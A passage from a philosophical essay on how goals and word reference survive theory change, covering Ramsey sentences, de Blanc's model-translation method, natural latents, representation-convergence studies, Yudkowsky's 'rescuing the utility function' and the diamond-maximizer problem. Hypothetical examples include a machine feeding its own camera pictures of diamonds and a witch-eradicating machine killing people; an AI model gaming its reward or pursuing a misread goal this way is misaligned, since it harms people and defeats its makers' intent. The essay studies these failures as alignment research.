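Worrall later stated his view using Ramsey sentences, as Grover Maxwell had done in the 1970s. A Ramsey sentence has variables in place of a theory's new terms, so it does not name the ether and seems to avoid the problem of empty names. But in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had already raised a serious objection to Bertrand Russell's similar view.

Suppose a theory posits three hidden things, A, B and C, and claims only that some relation holds between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. Any three objects fit this pattern, because in mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs. For a spoon, a cloud and the city of Paris, the relation can be the set containing the pairs spoon–cloud and cloud–Paris. The theory is therefore true as long as at least three things exist. In general, if every word left in a Ramsey sentence is about what people can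 observe, the sentence is true whenever its observable consequences are correct and the world contains enough things. Someone who claimed to know the structure behind the appearances would therefore know only the appearances and that at least a certain number of things exist.

The objection that Ramsey sentences are trivially true does not apply to David Lewis's, which keep words such as "material substance" and "contains", so the one for phlogiston is false. Structural realists could similarly require the hidden relation to be causal or natural. That seems the best reply, but it gives up the claim that we know only structure, and it brings back the question of whether anything fits the description. David Papineau, who favours replacing theories with their Ramsey sentences, admits that perhaps nothing comes close to satisfying the Ramsey sentences of most past theories.

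### Whether the rates apply to everyday words

Laudan's list consists almost entirely of things that scientists posited, and Mizrahi drew his samples from the vocabulary of modern science. None of these studies counts everyday words. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that pessimists have to show that our predecessors' failures are relevant to our own reliability. Similarly, anyone who applies the failure rate of terms like "caloric" to words like "warmth" has to show that the rate is relevant to everyday words.

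Everyday words are probably empty less often than scientific terms, because many of them name phenomena, and people have had samples of most of the rest for centuries. In Lavoisier's table, the words that smiths and builders had long used, such as "iron", "lead" and "lime", all kept their referents. But some everyday words, such as "witch" and "curse", name posits, and Fahrbach's argument doesn't cover them because they date from long before most scientific work. Everyday words also seem more likely to be like "weed" and "jade", which name real things that scientists classify differently, and a rate of reference failure doesn't count those cases.

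One could estimate how often words keep their reference by drawing nouns at random from Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary and tracing each to the present. "Whale" would count as a survivor, even though Johnson wrongly defined the whale as the largest of fish. "Witch" would count as empty, and "jade" would need a special rule because it turned out to cover two different minerals. The overall survival rate would almost certainly be very high, because most of the sample would be words like "spoon" and "dog". That rate would be weak evidence about words like "belief" and "health", and counting those separately would require agreement on which of them had survived.

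## Two formal proposals for carrying a goal into a new model

Even with a good estimate of how often words keep their referents, an agent would not know what to do about a particular goal when its model of the world changes. Two proposals from AI research bear on this problem. De Blanc's method translates a goal into the new model and always produces some answer. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about which variables are certain to carry over to the new model.

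### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent perceives something that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A lists the probabilities of each perception in each state. The old model has T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁.

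The agent's utility function U gives a number to each old state. To value the new states, de Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities. The map should depend on how the states are connected, not on their labels, and it should match two models with nearly the same structure nearly one to one.

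To find such a map he also uses a second one, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new. (It need not be a true inverse.) He wants each model to be able to simulate the other:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, acts there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts.
- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction.
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀. Both models should predict the same perceptions.

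He measures the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. It becomes infinite if one set gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the other. A program then adjusts both maps in small steps to reduce the total misfit as far as it can.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best φ from ten runs of the program was:

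| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave the four squares the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Averaging these values using each column of the table gives the five new squares the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should still go to the right end, as expected.

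Other goals carry over less neatly. Suppose the agent had wanted to be as far right as possible and valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The five squares would then be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. A step in the middle of the corridor would be worth about half as much as a step at either end, although the original goal valued every step equally.

The simulation is also poor in the middle. If the agent steps right from the third of the five squares, it arrives at the fourth, but translating into the old model and back gives that square a probability of only 36 per cent and the right-hand end about 50 per cent. No map could do much better, because a model with four squares cannot behave exactly like one with five.

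The method assumes that the agent has the same actions and sensors before and after the change, that one step takes the same time in both models, and that somebody can write both models out as matrices. A model with a million states needs a matrix of a trillion entries for each action. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He imagines programmers using it, before they turn the agent on, to translate a goal into every model the agent might adopt.

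### A best match is not always a good one

De Blanc's method resembles David Lewis's way of defining theoretical terms. De Blanc ignores the labels of the states, much as Lewis ignores a theory's new words, and looks for new states that stand in the right relations to one another and to the agent's perceptions. Both accept an imperfect fit, but Lewis requires a near-realizer to fit closely enough, and de Blanc sets no such requirement.

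In fact, the method cannot conclude that an old state has no counterpart. Suppose a ship's computer has the goal of landing on Sandy Island, and someone then loads a corrected chart without the island. In the old model, sailing to a certain position puts the ship at the island. If φ matched no new state to "at the island", the new model's simulation would give that outcome zero probability, and the misfit would be infinite. So φ has to match some new state to it, even if only slightly. The candidates are the patch of open sea where the old chart showed the island, which has the right neighbours, and some real island, which looks right but is in the wrong place.

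A slight match is enough to give the ship a destination. If the patch of sea has a 1 per cent probability of counting as Sandy Island and everywhere else has a lower one, a computer with no other goal will steer for that patch because it only compares the probabilities, whereas a human captain would report that there is no island.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which also discusses agents that learn their own models, allows that a goal may not carry over. Its example is a utility function worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its learned model that fits this specification, and there may be nothing that does. One could add a similar check to de Blanc's method by rejecting any map whose total misfit is too large, but someone would have to choose the threshold. The total could also be small even though the two models disagree about the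 one state the goal is about, because they agree about almost everything else.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is certain to exist. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things an agent can observe, and let Λ be a latent.

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
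- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas, such as the air by the window and the air by the door. You can work out almost exactly the same temperature from either portion, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules by the window move gives you practically no information about those by the door.

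The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use quite different latents to mediate between them. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is also redundant. So even if Bob has never heard of temperature, as long as his model fully explains why the air by the window resembles the air by the door, one can calculate the temperature from whatever he uses to explain it.

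To see why redundancy is enough, suppose one value of Bob's latent left the temperature equally likely to be 19 or 21 degrees. His latent mediates, so the two portions of air are independent given that value, and half the time one would be at 19 degrees and the other at 21. But Alice can read the temperature off either portion and always gets the same answer, so this cannot happen, and Bob's latent must determine the temperature.

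Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once you know the state of the air by the window, observing it again would teach you nothing more about the air by the door. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

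### The coin and the errors

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in them lead to small errors in the translation. They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is approximately redundant, because you can nearly always tell it from either batch alone. Once you know the second batch, your remaining uncertainty about the majority in the first averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Nearly all of this comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, which make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities. The theorem implies that once you know the bias, at most about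 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side remain, and a more careful calculation lowers this to 0.058.

Neither quantity is a perfect natural latent. The majority side does not mediate, because a batch with 900 heads suggests that the next will have about 900, and "mostly heads" omits this. The bias is not quite redundant. Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, but *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* points out that a second run of rolls doubles the evidence about the bias. This adds about half a bit of information, however long the runs are. If the bias were rounded to the nearest ten per cent, a single run would usually determine it, but the rounded figure would no longer explain all of the resemblance between the runs.

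### Phlogiston as an informal test

Phlogiston provides a rough illustration, though it is not one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. Suppose someone heats a kilogram of tin in a closed vessel of air and stops at an unknown point. Let X₁ be the weight gained by the contents of the crucible, and X₂ the volume of air that has disappeared. If all the tin has turned to ash, these are 270 grams and about 200 litres. Apart from measurement errors, the amount of oxygen the tin has taken up is a natural latent. You can work it out from either number, and once you know it, knowing one number doesn't help you predict the other any better.

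A phlogiston chemist could accept both measurements and suppose, like Chardenon, that phlogiston buoys up whatever contains it. He would then explain both numbers by the amount of phlogiston that has left the tin. His variable also meets the conditions, so the theorem implies that one can calculate it from the amount of oxygen. "Phlogiston lost" survives as a quantity even though no such substance leaves the tin, because the theorem guarantees a translation for the variable whether or not its description is true.

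Stahl wanted phlogiston to explain much more than this. If charcoal restores a calx by giving it phlogiston, either the charcoal used up or the metal produced should be enough to work out how much phlogiston was transferred. But the calx of mercury turns into metal without charcoal, so we cannot tell from the metal how much phlogiston the charcoal lost, and redundancy fails. Stahl's theory also did not predict the weights correctly, so he and Lavoisier would not have met the theorem's first requirement.

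### What the theorem requires

The requirement that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ is demanding, because scientists often change theories when the old one predicts badly. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that a theorist can protect a concept against future theories to the extent that the old theory was right about X₁ and X₂.

Two agents who make nearly the same predictions may still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post of theirs, describes a channel that carries messages a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million. But Alice's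 natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty because he expects no resemblance between input and output that a latent would need to explain.

*Minimal motivation of natural latents* calls this the main remaining loophole and suggests that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. Here one long message would settle the difference, since a million random bits would practically never match by chance. This helps agents who can run the test, but it also means a small amount of evidence can replace one concept with a completely different one.

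The agents must also divide what they observe in the same way. If Bob perceived only the total energy of the room, his model could not relate the air by the window to the air by the door. These shared observations play the same role in the theorem as already understood words do in Lewis's account. Anyone who thinks that a new theory changes even the observations, a view readers have often attributed to Kuhn, will reject this assumption. The assumption seems harmless for temperature, since people who disagreed about caloric could still put thermometers in the same two places.

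Finally, exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives a simple example. Alice sees the result of a fair coin flip, and Bob sees the same result 99 times in 100 and a fresh flip otherwise. What Alice sees still carries 0.955 bits of information about what Bob sees, out of a possible 1. But there is nothing both can work out with certainty, because every combination of results is possible. When two observations follow the bell curve and are correlated but not identical, no informative latent can meet both conditions exactly. If they are nearly identical, the best compromise still has an error of about a fifth of a bit on each condition. That error is small for a quantity like temperature, where one measurement can carry many bits, but large for a yes-or-no concept.

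### Whether trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds in the same environment will often use the same concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have sorted the world into much the same things before they hear it. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality, even if one network has seen only pictures and another only text.

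Researchers test this with pictures and their captions. They find each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and count how many the two lists share. They also use measures that compare all the distances at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the overall measures were misleading. Networks with longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and so do networks with more layers, because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. The paper estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common overall measure, but stayed at about 0.85 for shared neighbours. More capable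 networks therefore match better on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and compared which pairs were linked. More capable models agreed more on these links too, but the trend flattened as they required the distances to match more exactly.

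Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours were the nearest one per cent. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used 15 million. The share of neighbours common to a vision network and a language model fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while pairs of networks of the same type still shared 35 to 62 per cent. For a picture of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose, and the language model's are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest one per cent again, the agreement was stable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise attributes part of the fall to scale, and suggests that the competing studies may reflect different ways of looking at the same representations.

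Some of the similarity between models may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The trained models were more alike in how they represented their inputs than in how they reasoned about them.

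Researchers have had better results translating between networks, which is a separate matter. They often break a network's representations down into a dictionary of features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. Dictionaries trained separately have mostly different features, even when they describe the same network. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four language models from different families, and it worked 96.6 per cent as well as a dedicated dictionary for each. But their training method pushed the models towards the same features, so the result shows that a common vocabulary is possible but doesn't show that the models had developed one independently. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, collected representations from about 1,700 vision networks and found that the networks group things similarly but arrange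 them in incompatible ways, so translating between them requires an explicit map.

None of these studies checks mediation or redundancy, so they support Wentworth and Lorell only indirectly. The networks also learned mostly from pictures that people had chosen to take and text that people had written, so their training data already reflected human categories. With that reservation, a goal such as counting the cars in a street would probably carry over from one network to another. A goal that depends on finer distinctions, such as finding cars similar to a particular one, might not, because the vision network and the language model would select different cars.

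## Which pattern a goal stated in everyday words would follow

De Blanc's method starts from a goal already written as a utility function. Goals stated in everyday words are rarely that exact. Whether such a goal survives a change of theory depends on what the person cared about, which is often unclear from the words.

### What a goal attaches to

Suppose three keepers tend a sacred fire in a temple, and each says the goal is to keep the fire alive. They believe, as Aristotle did, that fire is an element, and they believe the temple's founders brought a portion of it to the hearth. Then a chemist convinces them that a flame is a reaction between gases, which rise and disperse as they burn, so none of the matter in today's flame was there yesterday.

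The first keeper wanted to keep the thing on the hearth going, whatever it was. Her goal attached to the referent, so she keeps adding wood. The second wanted to preserve the founders' portion of the element. His goal attached to a description that nothing fits, so it has lost its object, though the fire still burns. The third wanted the townspeople to have something to gather around in the evening. His goal attached to the role the fire plays in their lives. It survives unless the townspeople lose interest when they learn the chemistry, and an electric lamp might serve it as well.

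Asking each keeper whether a lamp would do could have shown the difference between them earlier. But most people never have to separate the thing, the description and the role, so they might not have an answer ready.

A goal can also fail to serve its purpose without any change of theory. In an example from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton asks what Lonnie would want himself to want if he knew all the facts about himself and his situation, and the answer is clear fluids. A friend who brings water serves the purpose of the request better than one who brings milk. This is easy to see because everyone knows why Lonnie wants the drink. If the purpose were less obvious, the friend might be replacing Lonnie's goal with his own.

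Goals can be about things outside a person's experience. Parents who buy life insurance, for example, are paying for something they will never experience. Some people think instead that all goals attach to experiences. According to an argument in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, people can only compare the experiences they expect to have, because the outside world affects their decisions only through the state of their mind. But a decision that depends on a state of mind can still be about the outside world.

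### Rescuing warmth

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed a rule for people who learn something surprising about what they value. He set it out in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects.

He imagines that people value warmth for itself. They like to feel warm, but they also want the world to be warm, much as they want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy. Scientists then show that heat is disordered kinetic energy. People try to picture jostling particles and feel nothing. They might conclude with horror that the universe contains no warmth and that their nerves have given them a false impression. Or they might conclude that warmth is real and consists of moving particles, as a sock consists of threads.

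Yudkowsky favours the second reaction. Human emotions respond to a picture of the world that people are born with, and he thinks it would be silly to demand that physics match that picture at the lowest level. Physicists have found only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, not that there is no such thing as heat. To be horrified by this finding, a person must also believe that only basic ingredients are worth caring about, which is a claim about value.

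His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still prefer them. He offers this as a norm, not a prediction, so a person who despairs on learning physics is not a counterexample.

He compares three kinds of agent:

1. A confused agent has the old feelings about warmth, has learned the new physics, and wants to resolve the tension.
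2. A second agent has erased every feeling about warmth and doesn't want those feelings back.
3. A third agent feels about disordered kinetic energy as people used to feel about warmth.

The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. A confused agent who wants only to be consistent could therefore become either. Yudkowsky admits this and appeals instead to the feelings the confused agent still has, which make the prospect of caring about nothing unattractive.

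The rule becomes more complicated when people have built a theory on top of the feeling. Suppose someone came to believe in caloric and decided that this fluid made warmth good. When physicists give up caloric, this person can give up on warmth altogether, or look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and apply the rule to that. Similarly, someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands and then loses faith can go back to the moral feelings that made the theory attractive.

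De Blanc's method could not do this. It can only look for the nearest match, because a utility function contains no record of how anyone came to have the goal.

Yudkowsky notes a drawback to going back. Belief in equal rights may owe a good deal to the belief that God created all souls equal, so someone who discarded every value that grew out of a factual mistake might lose it. Yudkowsky leaves open how much to keep. People also can't go back past feelings they were born with. He imagines aliens with an instinct to obey an all-knowing queen, who then discover that their queen doesn't know everything. They might decide to obey queens who know a lot.

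One of three objections that seem serious is that the rule relies on knowing what X consists of, and the textbook answer may be wrong. A person who moved their love of warmth to average kinetic energy would have to love something about liquid helium near absolute zero, because its atoms never stop moving. They should instead move it to whatever makes heat flow out of a body, which takes more physics to identify.

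A reader of the Arbital article objects that heat as people feel it is basic and kinetic energy is only a model of it. This is a reasonable account of the feeling, but Yudkowsky's example is about people who want the world to be warm when nobody is there to feel it.

Another difficulty comes from a question in the summary of a related Arbital article: should you bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when you know there is no orange juice in the refrigerator? Nobody would call lemonade a kind of orange juice, so the rule does not apply, though many people would be glad to get it. The rule tells people how to keep a goal whose object exists, but it helps much less with choosing a replacement.

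### Vindicating and debunking

Learning what a thing consists of is sometimes a reason to stop believing in it. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a thick, dense form of water that collected in narrow glass tubes, and others called it polywater. By 1973 its main champion, Boris Deryagin, had accepted that it was ordinary water with impurities. In a 1989 essay, Railton contrasted this with the identification of water as H₂O. Reducing water to H₂O vindicates people's belief in water, whereas reducing polywater to impure water debunks the belief in polywater.

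Polywater is a hard case for Yudkowsky's rule, because the stuff in the tubes did consist of something, namely dirty water. But a chemist who wanted to make polywater should not be satisfied with dirty water, because it is not the new form of water that made polywater interesting. H₂O, by contrast, does nearly everything people expected of water.

Railton's own subject is morality, and he doesn't think that false beliefs about a thing are enough to debunk it. He describes a knave who thinks that moralists have surrounded both justice and wealth with myths, such as that justice is its own reward and that the rich are never truly happy. The knave doesn't therefore doubt that wealth exists. Railton would judge a new definition of a word like "good" by whether it expresses a recognisable version of the old notion, can still guide people's evaluations, and helps to explain what happens to them.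 Lonnie's case meets the last test, since another traveller who drinks clear fluids recovers sooner.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), held that values are the things people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. According to Isserow (2020), in *Richard Joyce, Essays in Moral Skepticism*, Lewis accepted that nothing may be exactly as people think moral rightness is. One can then say either that nothing is right or that rightness is somewhat different from what people thought. Lewis preferred the second, "calm and conservative" response, and applied the word to something that fits it imperfectly but still deserves it. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper from the same symposium, also argues that a concept nothing fits can be revised instead of abandoned.

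Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, limits such generosity by arguing that some claims are non-negotiable, meaning that the word refers to nothing if they are false. He tests for them by imagining a foreign people with a word rather like "phlogiston". If we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston" on learning that they deny a certain claim, then that claim is non-negotiable. Stahl could not have said that oxygen was phlogiston and that he had merely been wrong to think it was stored in bodies and released by burning. Chemists agreed about which things to point to, such as flames, when they said that phlogiston was escaping, but the word still referred to nothing.

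Joyce's other example is the Polynesian *tapu*, a kind of pollution that can pass from things to people by touch and be washed off. European explorers could not translate it as "morally forbidden", and Joyce thinks nothing is tapu. An islander's goal of staying free of it therefore had no object, even if avoiding a corpse sometimes prevented an infection.

Joyce and Lewis disagree less about method than about particular words. Joyce remarks that it makes no difference whether we require a candidate to satisfy three claims but accept two as close enough, or require only two from the start. According to a review of *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce thinks morality presupposes reasons that bind people whatever they want, and that no such reasons exist. Railton also gives them up, but he thinks morality can do without them.

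Joyce later softened his position. In *Metaethical pluralism* (2012) he argued that Lewis's view and his own might both be permissible, with no fact deciding between them, and he borrowed Lewis's remark that the choice may be "a matter of temperament". Isserow suspects Lewis meant philosophical temperament. Lewis thought philosophers should start from what ordinary people believe and not defend theories they themselves cannot believe in everyday life, so the conservative answer was hardly optional for him. Isserow's point about Lewis is a good one, but it doesn't help anyone who has not already chosen a philosophical method.

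### Six goals

The table shows what happens to six goals under three accounts of reference, and which choice remains even when the science is complete.

| Goal | Causal theory | Descriptive theory | Reductionist view | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply clean water | Survives | Survives | Survives | What counts as clean |
| Keep a room at 20 degrees | Survives | Survives | Survives | Whether the air or the people matter |
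| Make diamonds | Survives | Fails if diamonds must be natural | Survives | Whether origin matters |
| Cure dropsy | Doubtful, as the samples share no hidden nature | Survives | Splits into several goals | Which patients to treat, and how |
| Remove the gene for a disease | Survives if the first cases share one altered gene | Survives if one gene makes the difference | Varies with the disease | Whether the gene or the illness matters |
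| Conserve vital force | Fails, unless the term named whatever keeps a body alive | Fails | Fails | What to aim at instead |

For the goal of supplying clean water, the accounts disagree about "water" only in unusual cases such as heavy water. LaPorte thinks chemists did not discover that heavy water is a kind of water, and *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) raises a difficulty for his view. Neither answer would change what a town supplies. New science is more likely to cause trouble for "clean". From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh promoted millions of wells so that villagers could stop drinking from ponds full of germs. In the 1990s it emerged that many of the wells contained arsenic, which has no taste or colour, and that tens of millions of people had been exposed to it. Nobody concluded that the wells had met the goal just because their water was free of germs. The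 goal attached to the role of clean water, which was to let people drink without falling ill, so new science could show that the wells had failed without changing the goal.

The goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees needs a definition of the temperature scale, because people can point to warm things but not to the number 20. Until 2019 that definition depended on the temperature at which ice, water and vapour can exist together, and now it depends on a fixed value for Boltzmann's constant. The two definitions agree to within about a ten-thousandth of a degree, so no thermostat needed adjusting, although a strict descriptive theorist might say that "20 degrees" acquired a new referent. The householder's purpose makes the goal harder to interpret than the new definition does, because a room with its air at 20 degrees feels more like 17 if the walls and windows average 14.

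In 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant burned diamonds and found that they gave as much carbon dioxide as the same weight of charcoal, so they were pure carbon. This reduction vindicated diamonds and showed people what to make them from. General Electric first made them in 1954. On the causal theory these were diamonds, because they had the same composition and crystal structure as the mined samples. Hendry, in *Chemistry*, points out that people may sort some materials by origin, so that a perfect artificial copy of silk, for example, would not be silk. If "diamond" worked like this, nobody could make one. Until 2018 the American Federal Trade Commission's guides for jewellers defined a diamond as a natural mineral. The commission then removed the word "natural", though sellers still have to say which stones come from a laboratory. No new fact about carbon required this change, so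 it was a decision. Someone who makes diamonds for drill bits can ignore it, but a manufactured stone won't satisfy a buyer who wants one that formed a billion years ago, whatever the guides call it.

The pattern that a goal of curing a named disease would follow depends largely on the name. Someone who wanted to cure scrofula in 1850 had a goal that Koch's discovery of the bacterium made clearer. Dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid in the body, followed a different pattern. In 1785 the English doctor William Withering reported that foxglove relieved many dropsical patients but not others. Doctors later learned that the fluid can come from a failing heart, which foxglove may help, or from diseased kidneys or a diseased liver. The usual predictions are reversed here. The causal theory, which worked so well for "water", has trouble because the patients share no hidden nature, though Putnam would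 let the visible symptoms determine what the word refers to. The descriptive theory has no trouble, because people did swell with fluid. As with Yudkowsky's example of the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper, which someone might have valued as one thing, the sensible course is to keep caring about all the patients but treat them differently, since dropsy probably has no single cure.

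"The gene for sickle cell disease" refers to something, but "the gene for type 2 diabetes" mostly doesn't, so which pattern a goal follows depends on the whole phrase and not on the word "gene". Even when the phrase does refer to a gene, people who say they want to be rid of it may care about different things. A patient who wants attacks of pain to end cares about what the gene does, while a couple who don't want to pass it on care about the gene itself.

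**Vital force.** On all the accounts, this goal fails if the physician meant a special force. Joyce's test gives the same result, since few people would translate a foreign word as "vital force" if its users thought it was only a name for chemistry. A physician who used the term loosely, for whatever keeps a patient alive, can apply Yudkowsky's rule directly and go on caring about breathing, circulation and the rest.

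Replacing the vital force with its nearest substitute could do harm. The body's store of chemical energy is perhaps the closest thing to a force that a patient can use up, and a physician could conserve it by keeping the patient in bed. But weeks of bed rest waste the muscles and make blood clots more likely. It works much better to return to the goal the physician presumably had before he heard of the vital force, which was for his patients to recover.

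Some vitalists may have revered the vital force itself and valued a living body mainly because the force was in it. Yudkowsky would ask such a person to remember what they felt about living things before they learned the theory. If they remember no such feeling, no account of reference gives them a reason to care about a patient.

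## What fixes the reference of a goal term in an artificial system

A physician who stops believing in the vital force can go back to what he wanted before he heard of it, but a machine may have no earlier wish to go back to. It also lacks what the causal theory uses to explain reference in people, who point to samples, intend to use a word as others do, and rely on experts. Something else has to fix the reference of a machine's goal terms, perhaps the examples used to train it, the texts it learned from, or the intentions of the people who make and use it.

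### The diamond machine

AI researchers often discuss an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that they chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond in the world is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

The machine's makers may still not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and build a machine that can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. The machine then observes things that only quantum physics explains. The simplest explanation open to it is that a gigantic computer, itself built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, and what it would do in ours is hard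 to predict. In effect, its goal covers only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist. A person would instead conclude that carbon atoms have parts. According to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for making this inference. That is a little too strong, since de Blanc's map between models is a candidate, though a poor one.

Even if a machine's makers knew exactly what diamond is, they might not know where diamonds appear in the machine's model of the world. AIXI, a theoretical design, considers every computer program that could predict its inputs. One of those programs might contain a perfect model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in it. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents bears on when a model would contain such a concept. Rewarding the machine for seeing diamonds fails as de Blanc's thermometer goal did,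 because the machine could put pictures of diamonds in front of its own camera. According to Arbital, this difficulty will probably arise first, since a machine is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

Even a good translation of a goal into a new theory leaves some cases open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so one could make diamond from it, though half of the atoms would turn into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The old goal of making diamond does not settle whether this material counts. The machine could ask its programmers, but if it also defines a programmer in terms of indivisible atoms, it may be unable to find any programmers.

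### Pärnpuu's classification

Pärnpuu thinks it is naive to look for a single solution to all such crises. He sorts them by how the machine's old model differs from its new one.

| Kind of change | Example | What might carry the goal over |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Heat turns out to be molecular motion | A bridge law |
| Multiple realisation | Different brain states turn out to produce pain | More observation, or a grasp of both theories |
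| Incommensurability | Einstein's physics replaces Newton's | A grasp of both theories, if anything |
| New surroundings | A language program starts to register punctuation | Keeping the model that does better by the original measure |
| New social meaning | "Person" comes to cover people once enslaved | Observing how people speak and behave |

The first kind may be rarer than he suggests. Temperature is one thing in a gas and another in the radiation inside an empty oven, so his example of heat arguably belongs in the second row.

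Pärnpuu treats goals whose object does not exist as a special case, because the fault lies in the makers' original goal. Suppose people who believed that witches cause disease had built a machine to eradicate witches and measured its success by the level of disease. The machine would kill people until it registered that disease had not decreased. He finds it hard to see what could justify a step from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases". But the measure of success still has an object, because disease exists. If the makers had counted dead witches instead, the results would not have revealed the mistake.

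### Training examples as samples

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think the causal theory can be adapted to machines. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes the number mean anything about her finances. With an ordinary program, the code can explain what the output is about. If a program prints that 5009 is prime because it has tried every smaller number above 1 and found none that divides it, its output is about primes. SmartCredit's calculations don't explain its score in this way, and with other training data the same network might have predicted people's favourite films.

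Cappelen and Dever therefore look outside the network for what fixes the reference of its output. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything and has no intention to use a word as others do. But its programmers labelled many old cases as high or low risk, and training adjusted the network until its answers mostly matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this history makes its output refer to the property of being high risk.

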